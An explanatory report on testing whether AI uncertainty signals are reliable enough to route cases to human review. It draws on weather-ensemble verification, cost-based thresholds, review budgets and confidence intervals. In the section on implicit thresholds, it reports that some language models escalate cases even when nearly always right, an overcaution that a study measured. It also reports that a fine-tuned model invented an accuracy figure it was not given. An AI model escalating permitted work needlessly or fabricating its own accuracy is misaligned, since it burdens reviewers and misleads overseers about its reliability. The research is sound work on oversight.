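# Judging whether AI uncertainty estimates are reliable enough to trigger deferral to humans

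## Uncertainty signals, deferral and the tools borrowed from weather forecasting

Deferral, also called escalation, is the practice of handing a case to a person instead of acting on an AI system's output. Many systems decide when to defer using an uncertainty signal, a number produced alongside the output that is meant to show how likely or how large its error is. The system defers when the signal crosses a fixed threshold and acts otherwise. This works only if the signal tracks the system's actual errors.

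In the Dutch breast cancer screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test on past exams in which an AI model took over part of this work. For every exam, the model produced a probability of malignancy and an uncertainty score. When the uncertainty was low, the model's result was final: a recall for further tests if the probability was above a threshold, and normal otherwise. When the uncertainty was high, two radiologists read the exam as usual. The researchers had 41,469 exams from 15,522 women and used half of the data to choose the thresholds and the other half to test the scheme. The model handled 38% of exams alone. Rates of cancer detection (6.6 per 1,000 exams, against 6.7 for double reading) and recall (23.6 per 1,000,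 against 23.9) were almost unchanged.

Deferral based on uncertainty would have missed one cancer that the original screening found. A 52-year-old woman with ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer, had a malignancy score of 30, too low for recall, and an uncertainty of 0.57, which counted as certain, so no radiologist would have looked at her images. Two other women, both with invasive cancers, had malignancy scores of 40 and 44, also too low for recall, but their uncertainties of 0.86 and 0.98 would have sent their images to radiologists. The first woman's case was a confident error, the more dangerous of the two ways in which deferral fails, because nobody reviews the case and nothing marks it as doubtful.

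The other failure is needless referral, where a case goes to a person even though the AI output was right. Radiologists still had to read 62% of the exams, and only 8.6 in 1,000 of those contained a cancer. Moving the threshold reduces one failure but increases the other, so the best threshold depends on how harmful an error is compared with the burden of a review.

Before this trial, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed much the same division of labour, which they called "decision referral", in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. The idea applies to language models with little change. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), a model answers multiple-choice questions on its own when its confidence reaches the threshold and defers to a human otherwise. Accepted cases are those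 in which the AI's output is used without human review. Coverage is the share of all cases that are accepted, and risk is the error rate among them. If 600 of 1,000 questions clear the threshold and 30 of those answers are wrong, coverage is 60% and risk is 5%.

Readers can infer little about one model's confidence figures from another's. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) compared language models on recorded human decisions in five domains, including loan approval and content moderation. The models misjudged their own accuracy in different ways, and neither architecture nor size predicted how readily a model escalated.

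Developers can get an uncertainty signal in several ways. They can train several networks separately and measure how much their outputs differ. With a single language model, they can draw repeated answers to one question and see how many agree (semantic entropy is a version of this that first groups the answers by meaning). They can also use the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which is a word or word fragment. The simplest way is to ask the model how sure it is and use the percentage or phrase it writes, called its stated confidence. Separately trained networks and repeated answers both produce an ensemble, a set of predictions for the same case. Each prediction is called a member, and the spread is how far the members are from one another, usually measured by their standard deviation.

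### Why forecasters had to check their ensembles

Meteorologists use the same vocabulary because they had the same problem first. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began in 1979 by running its computer model once per forecast. According to ECMWF's history of its ensembles, some of these forecasts stayed good for many days and others went badly wrong within one or two. Small errors in the starting conditions grow faster when the atmosphere is in an unpredictable state.

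In October 1987 a violent storm that forecasters had missed hit southern England. Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, uses the episode to argue that good average accuracy is not enough, because after a few bad misses, users who cannot tell which forecasts will fail begin to distrust them all. Palmer, who had a leading part in building ECMWF's ensembles, also thought that a bare warning of low accuracy would have been of limited use in 1987, since it would not have told anyone that a storm was possible. Such a warning is enough for deferral, because the person who takes over the case can work out what the machine may have missed.

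Weather forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and use the spread of the results to measure confidence. A narrow spread suggests that the weather is predictable. ECMWF has done this operationally since December 1992, at first with 33 runs, and its *Twenty-five years of ensemble forecasting* gives the later number as 51.

Close agreement among an ensemble's forecasts can also mean that something is wrong with the ensemble. *25 years of ensemble forecasting at ECMWF* (Buizza and Richardson, 2017) reports that in trials during the 1980s, ECMWF added random disturbances to the starting conditions, but the forecasts stayed too similar to be informative. The model smoothed out the disturbances, whereas the real atmosphere would have let them grow. ECMWF then chose the disturbances that grow fastest. Even so, according to Palmer, the spread was somewhat too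 small by day 7 outside the tropics and far too small by day 3 within them. A spread too small for the errors that occur is called underdispersion, and it is the ensemble's form of overconfidence. It arose partly because all members ran the same model, so their disagreement reflected uncertainty about the starting conditions but not about the model. Larger starting disturbances could have corrected the spread at day 7, but only by making it too wide in the first days. In 1998 ECMWF instead began to add random changes to the model's physics during each run. In 2016 the British and American global ensembles still had errors larger than their spread.

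Forecasters therefore learned to test an ensemble against what happened afterwards. In a reliable ensemble, as Buizza and Richardson describe it, events forecast with 80% probability occur 80% of the time, and the average spread equals the average error of the ensemble mean. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), which presents an AI weather model, describes the same idea as interchangeability, meaning that the observation should look like one more member. One tool for checking this is the rank histogram, which counts how often the observation falls at each position among the sorted members. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) discusses how to read these histograms.

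AI weather models now go through the same tests. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), the ratio of spread to error was between 0.43 and 0.68 for the estimate of the current weather, which is severe underdispersion, but between 0.91 and 1.10 for the forecast one day ahead. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) shows that spread can equal error on average even in an unreliable ensemble.

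### From forecasts to answers

The translation to other AI systems is simple on paper.

| | Weather ensemble | Networks that predict a number | Language model that answers a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | One run of the weather model | Output of one separately trained network | One sampled answer |
| Observation | Measured weather | Measured value | Correct answer |
| Spread | Standard deviation of the runs | Standard deviation of the outputs | Disagreement among the samples |
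| Error | Distance from ensemble mean to observation | Distance from ensemble mean to measured value | Whether the chosen answer is wrong |

For numerical outputs the correspondence is direct, because spread and error are in the same unit and one can be divided by the other. *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (2020) treats separately trained networks as forecasters treat the runs of a physical model. It also cautions that even in a perfect ensemble, the spread predicts the average error over many cases, not the error in each case. If a spread of 2 degrees is exactly right and errors follow a normal distribution, about a third of the errors will still exceed 2 degrees and one in twenty will exceed 4. A single large or small error is therefore weak evidence of whether a signal is reliable.

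Weather forecasters' tools need adapting for answers that are either right or wrong. In *Creating and evaluating uncertainty estimates with neural networks for environmental-science applications*, Haynes, Lagerquist and colleagues (2023) apply these tools to neural networks for both numerical and yes/no predictions, but some of the tools don't work for yes/no predictions. Suppose seven of ten sampled answers agree. If agreement is coded as 1 and disagreement as 0, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.46. Because the standard deviation follows from the mean, it adds no information, and the ensemble reduces to a single probability. The test is therefore to check whether answers with 70% agreement are right 70% of the time, instead of comparing spread with error.

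If each ensemble member is itself a probability, some spread remains, but it no longer has to match the error. For example, ten networks that all give a fair coin toss a 50% chance of heads have no spread, yet each misses the outcome, coded 0 or 1, by 0.5. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Convective Initiation Nowcasting Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) avoids this problem by using the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes. It forecasts whether storm clouds will begin to form within the hour, discards the most uncertain forecasts step by step, and checks whether the score of the rest improves. This is close to what deferral does, but it tests only whether the uncertain forecasts were the bad ones.

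A deeper difference is where the ensemble members come from. ECMWF designs its disturbances to imitate known sources of error. Networks that differ only in their random starting values and the order of their training data are not designed this way, nor are ten answers drawn from one language model. Such members can easily be wrong together, and Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, point out that errors common to all members do not show up in the spread. Weather ensembles were underdispersive for years even with carefully built members, so there is good reason to suspect that these AI ensembles are too.

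### The order of risk and its size

A signal can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 10% of the outputs with a stated 10% risk of error should be wrong. Ranking, or discrimination, is how well the signal assigns higher uncertainty to wrong outputs than to right ones, whatever scale it uses. Suppose an AI system meets five kinds of case equally often and has two signals that can be compared.

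| Kind of case | Actual error rate | Risk according to signal X | Risk according to signal Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1% | 27% |
| B | 10% | 2% | 27% |
| C | 20% | 4% | 27% |
| D | 40% | 8% | 27% |
| E | 60% | 12% | 27% |

Signal X ranks the kinds of case correctly by risk but understates every probability by a factor of five. Whether this matters depends on the deferral rule. An office with enough staff to review 40% of cases would review kinds D and E, the best choice available, and the error rate among accepted cases would fall from 27% to about 12%. An office that reviews every case with a risk above 15% would review nothing, because signal X never rises above 12%. It would expect an error rate of 5.4% but get 27%. With correct probabilities, the same rule would have sent C, D and E to review and left an error rate of 7.5% among the accepted cases.

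Signal Y, by contrast, is perfectly calibrated, since it gives every output a 27% chance of being wrong and 27% of all outputs are wrong, but it is useless for choosing among cases. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* about any constant confidence equal to the average accuracy. The office with the 40% quota could only pick cases at random, and the office with the 15% rule would review everything.

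An underdispersed numerical ensemble has too little spread for its errors. Like the factor of five in signal X, this distorts the size of the uncertainty estimates but can leave their order intact. Gallant and Wilson trained ten networks to predict river flow in 269 catchments in western Canada. The typical error was about twice the spread at ordinary flows and about four times the spread at the highest predicted flows, yet sorting the predictions by spread gave a nearly ideal order. Some of the gap between error and spread comes from errors in the flow measurements, which no ensemble of this kind could reflect, and sorting by predicted flow alone worked almost as well. Still, the spread would have been a sensible way to pick days for a second look, although a forecaster who used it as a margin of error would have been most overconfident at the highest predicted flows.

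### Missing knowledge and noise in the outcome

Even a well-calibrated 50% can reflect either aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the outcome itself, or epistemic uncertainty, which is knowledge the model lacks, for example because its training data contained few similar cases. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the aleatoric kind, in which two patients have identical symptoms but one has the flu and the other an allergy. A model that sees only the symptoms cannot tell them apart, however much data it has learned from.

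The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the definition used. Haynes and colleagues note that mathematicians count only true randomness as aleatoric, whereas machine-learning researchers count everything that stems from the given dataset. Under the machine-learning definition, the boundary moves when the data change. For example, adding a laboratory result to each patient's record removes much of the noise, but the model then has a more complicated relation to learn and may need data from more patients, so its epistemic uncertainty can rise.

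An ensemble can separate noise from missing knowledge. Lin and colleagues set out the standard formula, in which the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction, measured as entropy, is the average entropy of the members' own predictions plus a term for their disagreement. If two networks both put the chance of flu at 50%, the total is one bit and all of it is noise. If one network gives 0% and the other 100%, the average and the total are the same, but all the uncertainty is disagreement, which indicates missing knowledge. A single language model is an ensemble of one, so its disagreement term is always zero and the formula counts all its uncertainty as noise, including any that comes from missing knowledge. Researchers have had to use substitutes, such as small ensembles of fine-tuned variants, or probes that read the model's internal states.

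The right response depends on the source of the uncertainty. Lin and colleagues recommend a clarifying question when the request is ambiguous, and a search for information or deferral when the model lacks a fact. Deferring the flu-or-allergy case to a doctor helps if the doctor can examine the patient or order a test, but not if the doctor has only the same list of symptoms, however accurate the uncertainty signal is.

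Published tests of language models rarely cover this problem. Devic and colleagues reviewed 40 methods for estimating the uncertainty of language models and the 22 benchmarks most often used to evaluate them. Only one benchmark deliberately included noise in the outcome, in the form of ambiguous questions. The rest consist largely of questions with one correct answer, whereas two loan applications or emergency admissions with identical files can end differently.

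## Setting the threshold from the costs of errors and of human review

An office that reviews every case with a risk above 15% needs a reason for choosing 15%, and the costs of errors and reviews can supply one. Let p be the probability that the AI's output is right, c_w the cost of acting on a wrong output, and c_l the cost of a human review. If the system acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w. If it defers, and the reviewer always gets the case right, the cost is c_l. Acting is therefore cheaper when

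(1 − p) × c_w < c_l, or equivalently p > 1 − c_l/c_w.

The right-hand side, 1 − c_l/c_w, is the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that only this threshold minimizes expected cost when the probabilities are correct. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the operator can decide how many reviews avoiding one error is worth without putting a price on the error. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.75. The 15% limit, which is a threshold of 0.85, would be right if an error cost about 6.7 times as much as a review.

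Some systems need more than one threshold because their errors differ in cost. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. They assumed, for illustration, that a missed warm day costs as much as 100 human reviews and a false alarm as much as three. When the classifier predicts a safe day, its only possible error is a miss, so it should defer if the chance of error is above 1%. When it predicts a warm day, its only possible error is a false alarm, so it should defer only if the chance of error is above 33%.

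The rule requires the true p, but in practice the system has only an estimate. Suppose that an error costs four times as much as a review and that the estimate is always 0.10 too high. The system then acts whenever the true p is above 0.65, when it should act only above 0.75. If the true p is 0.70, the estimate is 0.80 and the system acts, at an expected cost of 0.30 × 4c_l = 1.2c_l. A review would have cost c_l, so overconfidence adds 0.2c_l to the expected cost.

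The overconfidence changes decisions only for cases with a true p between 0.65 and 0.75, so the total loss depends on how many such cases there are. Underconfidence of 0.10 also causes losses, by sending cases with a true p between 0.75 and 0.85 to unnecessary review. The same overconfidence does more harm when errors cost more. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, the threshold is 0.95, and an overconfident system that acts on a case with a true p of 0.86 adds 1.8c_l to the expected cost.

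### When the reviewer can also be wrong

A reviewer who errs with probability h adds h × c_w to the cost of deferral. The threshold then becomes 1 − h − c_l/c_w, which is 0.70 if h is 0.05 and an error costs four times as much as a review. The system should defer only if its chance of error exceeds the reviewer's by more than c_l/c_w, or 25 percentage points in this example. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses a deferral cost of this form, with a weight on the expert's error plus a fixed charge for consultation.

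The AI's and the reviewer's chances of error must refer to the same case. Suppose a reviewer errs on 5% of all scans but on 30% of blurred ones, and the AI has a 60% chance of reading a particular blurred scan correctly. A system that uses the reviewer's average error rate would defer, because 0.60 is below the resulting threshold of 0.70. But deferral has an expected cost of c_l + 0.30 × 4c_l = 2.2c_l, while acting on the AI's reading has an expected cost of 0.40 × 4c_l = 1.6c_l. The operator therefore needs to know how often reviewers err on the kinds of cases the system sends them.

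In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed classifiers with a "reject option", which lets them withhold an answer at a fixed cost. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) explain in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the best such classifier abstains when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of rejection. This original form of the rule does not include a human reviewer and assigns every rejection the same cost, whatever happens to the case afterwards.

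Learning to defer replaces this fixed cost with one that depends on how well a particular expert performs. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces the idea to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag prove that if reviews are free and all errors cost the same, the best policy defers whenever the expert is at least as likely as the AI to be right on that case. Their framework can also include a cost for each consultation, and it reduces to Chow's rule if the cost of deferral is constant.

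Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together, using records of the expert's decisions. They give an example with two groups of cases, where the expert classifies one group perfectly and the classifier is too simple to fit both. If the classifier is trained separately, on all the cases and without regard to the expert, it may fit neither group. Joint training lets it concentrate on the group where the expert helps less.

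No training method can fully solve the problem if the human has information that the system lacks. A doctor may know one patient well and another hardly at all, while the system receives identical scans for both. The system can then use only the doctor's average accuracy over such patients, even if the doctor is better than the AI for one and worse for the other. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that the best available deferral rule generally falls short of the ideal one in these cases.

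### Review budgets and cost thresholds

Some organizations can't say what a review costs but know how many they can carry out. They can use a budget rule and defer a fixed share of cases, such as the most uncertain 10%. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow with deriving the best policy for this situation too, in 1957. Franc and colleagues show that it has the same form as the cost-based policy, since both defer cases whose risk is above a cutoff. Under the budget rule, the cutoff depends on the budget instead of the cost of deferral.

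A budget rule needs only good ranking, so signal X was good enough for the office that could review 40% of its cases. Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Auditing the Judge* that any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leads to the same decisions. A correction that only rescales confidence therefore does little to improve a budget rule's decisions. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) found in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that such corrections rarely change the ranking, so they hardly narrow the gap between a real classifier and one that ranks its errors perfectly.

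Gulati and Wunder also give a formula for the error rate that remains after review:

error rate among accepted cases = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) / (1 − share of cases reviewed).

If 10% of outputs are wrong and reviewing the most uncertain 10% catches 40% of the errors, 6.7% of the outputs accepted without review are still wrong. The uncertainty signal has to rank outputs well at the review budget in use, meaning the share of outputs that can be reviewed. In one experiment on mathematics problems, Gulati and Wunder could not establish a difference between two signals in AUROC, which measures ranking across all budgets. But when only 5% of answers could be reviewed, one signal caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors than the other.

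Thresholds set from costs also require correct probabilities, especially near the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. In the river study, Yu and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate the classifier's risk of error. It ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869, and had a slightly better Brier score. But decisions based on it cost more, 0.567 review units per day against 0.416, and sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%. The model had to estimate risks of around 1%, and Yu and colleagues had only 1,195 days of data to train it on. They conclude that estimating such small risks would require a longer record.

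A 10% review budget covers the same share of cases whether almost every output that day is right or half are wrong, whereas a cost threshold with correct probabilities would lead to more reviews on the bad day. Ranking cases by uncertainty also puts them in the wrong order if some errors cost much more than others. A case with a 10% chance of an error that costs as much as 100 reviews should be reviewed before one with a 40% chance of an error that costs as much as three. Yu and colleagues therefore rank cases by the expected saving from a review, and *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the ranking should also reflect whether a reviewer could fix the error. When the ranking includes costs, the size of each probability matters again, because a distortion that preserves the order of the risks can still change the order of the savings.

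An operator can also set a reliability target for the whole system and look for the policy that meets it with the least human review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this for 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audit cases, using each agent's stated confidence to decide which results a clinician should review. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. Meeting a target of 76% required review of 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The method sets the cutoff using cases with known answers, so the stated confidence doesn't have to be a correct probability, but it does require a figure for how often the reviewers succeed.

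### Whether the operator or the model applies the threshold

The operator can apply the threshold in ordinary code that reads the uncertainty signal and routes the case. Alternatively, a language model can decide whether to act or escalate, with or without instructions about costs. Researchers then have to infer its threshold from its choices.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the implicit escalation thresholds of eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The main tests used human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films. The model first predicted the human's decision, then chose either to implement its prediction or to escalate. The prompt included an accuracy figure from a simple statistical model, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. For each model, they plotted how often it escalated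 at different levels of accuracy and fitted a straight line. They took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% escalation as the model's implicit threshold.

These thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. According to the fitted line, a model with a threshold over 100% would escalate more than half of its cases even if its predictions were always right. The smaller GPT-5-nano had a higher threshold than GPT-5-mini, at 91%, but in the Qwen3.5 family the smaller model had the lower threshold (56% against 81%). If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold should be 75%, so GPT-5-mini would act too often and GPT-5-nano would escalate too often.

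The straight line is a rough summary, because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead fits a logistic curve to the model's confidence and the question's difficulty, and finds the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the accuracy figure from the prompt. They worked out which figure would have produced each model's new escalation rate, and treated it as the model's estimate of its own accuracy. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates ranged from 38 points too low in one loan condition to 27 points too high in one toxic-comment condition. The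 method assumes that a model keeps the same threshold without the figure. If the model becomes more cautious, the method will understate the model's estimate of its own accuracy.

The researchers also tried to move two of the models toward the 75% threshold by stating in the prompt that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, allowing more reasoning, or doing both. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the threshold.

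| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The baseline prompt didn't state the costs, so the models couldn't calculate that the right threshold was 75%. Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason at length. Even with stated costs and long reasoning, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice about one time in eight.

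Fine-tuning worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the accuracy figure from the prompt, calculated the expected cost of acting and compared it with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice in 98% to 100% of cases, including those about films, which were not in its training. But it had learned only to apply the rule, not to estimate p. When the prompt omitted the accuracy figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with that. Its score fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as a review.

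Other researchers have expressed the threshold as a scoring rule in the prompt and left models to judge their own chances of being right. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a correct answer earns 1 − τ points, a wrong answer loses τ and an abstention earns nothing, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above τ. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a correct answer and varied the penalty for a wrong one from 0.1 to 100 points. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 10/11, or about 91%, but the models still answered almost everything. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports the same result for 11 frontier models with penalties of up to 100.

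A model can abstain often without following the stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. With a stated threshold of 0.75, an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability that their answer was right. Moon also cites a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four would have scored higher by always abstaining.

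These results favour applying the threshold in code, where the operator can change it when costs change and be sure that the system follows it. Wang and colleagues tried this using ten models' stated confidence on very hard questions, with penalties of 10 or more. The average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, improved for every model, for example from −0.54 to −0.09 for GPT-5-mini. But the stated confidence was much too high, so all ten models still scored below zero, the score a model would get by always abstaining.

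Moon applied a threshold in code to recalibrated probabilities, which guaranteed that the models would never answer more questions as the threshold rose. But when the recalibration used one set of trivia questions and the test used another, this method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than instructing the models to answer or abstain.

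## Collecting the cases on which the signal is tested

An operator can set a threshold only after measuring how often the system errs at each level of the signal. That measurement requires a set of test cases, each with a recorded uncertainty signal and a known outcome.

The operator starts by defining an error, because the measured error rate depends on the definition. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports failure rates for language models under three definitions. The strict one counts only harmful answers, the medium one adds failures to refuse, and the broad one adds gibberish. Gemma failed to refuse in 14.1% of its answers but produced almost no gibberish, while 6.1% of GPT-OSS's answers were gibberish. The strict definition counts neither problem. For deferral, the definition should cover the same errors as the cost c_w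 used to set the threshold.

Next, the operator draws cases at random from the stream the system will handle, including easy and badly scanned ones. If the system will serve new people, nobody in the test should appear in the training data. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, warns that a classifier can otherwise score better by using personal quirks that won't recur in new people.

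The model's training data may be unknown. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested a published model that predicts a robot's movements and found no record of its training data. The model's error was nearly the same on eight recordings (0.083) as on two others (0.085). A model that Singh trained on the eight had an error of 0.075 on them and 0.12 on the other two. The published model might have been trained on all ten recordings or none, so Singh never describes its results as a test on unseen data.

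The operator then runs the system with the prompt and settings planned for real use, and stores each signal before anyone knows whether the output was right. Graders have to check every output, including the high-confidence ones that nobody would review in practice.

The operator also fixes the thresholds, subgroups and sample size before seeing any results. Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of accepted cases in each of ten subgroups, and the test includes 59 accepted cases from each. The chance that a particular subgroup shows no errors is 0.95^59, or about 5%, but the chance that at least one of the ten shows none is 39%. A tester who picks the best subgroup afterwards would often report a success that is only luck. Singh guarded against this by committing decision rules to a public, time-stamped record before collecting the data, but committed one rule 2.9 hours after its runs had finished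 and withdrew the claim that it had been fixed in advance.

### How many cases a test needs

If the true error rate among accepted cases is q, the chance of finding no errors in n independent cases is (1 − q)^n. A test without errors rules out a rate of q or more with 95% confidence if this chance is at most 5%, which requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q).

For q = 5%, the result is 58.4, so the test needs 59 cases. For q = 1%, it is 298.07, so the test needs 299. Manufacturers use the same arithmetic to test batches of products, and Jose (2023) calls it the success-run theorem. If n cases contain no errors, the error rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n. If the sample contains one error, the test needs over 50% more cases.

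| Error rate to rule out | Accepted cases needed with no errors | Accepted cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

These numbers refer to accepted cases. If the system accepts 60% of cases, the operator has to draw about 500 to get 299 accepted ones.

The minimum sample also fails many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 1%, far below the 5% limit, has only a 55% chance of completing 59 cases without an error. A larger sample with a few permitted errors improves its chance of passing, but the operator must choose both numbers before testing. Adding cases after a failure until the system passes would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

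Each subgroup needs enough cases of its own. In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing an AI chatbot that renews prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot could originally move to its second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications needs 250. If 250 prescriptions were spread evenly over ten groups, a group with no errors in its 25 cases could still have a true error rate of 11%.

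### Intervals for an error rate

Most tests find some errors, and the operator then needs a confidence interval for the error rate. With k errors in n cases and an observed rate of p̂ = k/n, the textbook 95% interval, called the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

When the sample contains no errors, the Wald interval has zero width, as if the test had proved the system perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticize its use on small benchmarks for this reason. The ordinary bootstrap has the same defect, because it draws new samples from the observed cases, and if those contain no errors, neither will the new samples. In Anglin's simulations of a classifier that was right 95% of the time, Wald intervals from 20 cases contained the true value only 66% of the time.

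The Wilson interval contains every error rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, where the standard error comes from the candidate rate instead of the observed rate. With z = 1.96, its limits are

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4).

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time but is somewhat wider as a result. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, while Anglin considers both reasonable.

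For three errors in 300 accepted cases, the Wald interval runs from −0.1% to 2.1%, the Wilson interval from 0.3% to 2.9%, and the Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.2% to 2.9%. These intervals are two-sided, so their upper limits are higher than one-sided upper bounds would be. With no errors in 59 cases, for example, the one-sided upper bound is 5.0%, but the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval reaches 6.1%.

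Even the better intervals leave a wide range of possible error rates, because precision depends mainly on the number of errors, not the number of cases. A count of k errors has a relative uncertainty of roughly 1.96/√k. To measure an error rate of 0.1% to within half its value, a tester would need about 15 errors, and so about 15,000 graded cases. If uncertain outputs are wrong 40% of the time, about 40 of them would yield as many errors. Deferral lets confident errors through, and these are also the errors that take the most cases to count. The single missed cancer in the Dutch screening test is compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6.

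### Cases that are not independent

All these calculations assume independent cases, but answers to several questions about one document, or to several requests from one user, tend to be right or wrong together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends standard errors that allow for such clusters. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test gave about as much information as 1,030 independent questions.

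An operator can estimate in advance how much clustering will reduce the effective sample size. If each cluster contains B cases and the correlation within clusters is ρ, clustering multiplies the variance by about 1 + ρ(B − 1), a factor called the design effect. Suppose ten users contribute 30 accepted cases each and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 3.9, so the 300 cases provide about as much information as 77 independent ones, and a test without errors rules out only error rates above about 3.9%, instead of 1%. The operator has to take ρ from earlier data, since a sample without errors can't show whether errors cluster.

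Adding users improves precision more than adding cases from the same users. For a classifier with 90% accuracy and the same ρ, Anglin calculates that 400 texts give a margin of error of 4.3 percentage points if each person wrote ten of them, but 9.3 points if each wrote 50. Treating texts from the same person as independent can be a worse problem than having few people. In simulations with about 30 texts per person, nominal 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true value only about 65% of the time.

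A cluster bootstrap draws whole users or documents with replacement, keeps all their cases, and recalculates the error rate. After 1,000 or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The method needs a fair number of clusters. Singh had four independent trajectories for some comparisons, so only 256 resamples were possible, and even a difference in the same direction on all four could not be statistically significant.

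Repeated runs of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps, also form clusters when they share a task. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested agents on 24 tasks with different models, faults and random seeds, and resampled by task. More runs of the same tasks would have improved the estimates for those 24 but added little information about other tasks.

The same caution applies to *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), in which language models translated descriptions into an engineering notation. All 604 combinations of prompt and model eventually passed a conformance check, and on that basis the paper reports a failure rate below about 0.5%. If the four models received the same prompts, there were only 151 different prompts. If results for the same prompt were also perfectly correlated, the bound would be about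 2%.

### Mistakes in grading

Graders also make mistakes, and these can make a calibrated signal look miscalibrated. Suppose a grader marks 2% of right outputs as wrong and 10% of wrong outputs as right. If the true error rate is e, the measured rate will be

0.90e + 0.02(1 − e).

Among confident outputs with a true error rate of 1%, the measured rate is 2.9%, so the signal looks overconfident by a factor of almost three. Most of the errors counted in that 2.9% would be grading mistakes. Among doubtful outputs, a true rate of 50% is measured as 46%, which makes the signal look slightly underconfident.

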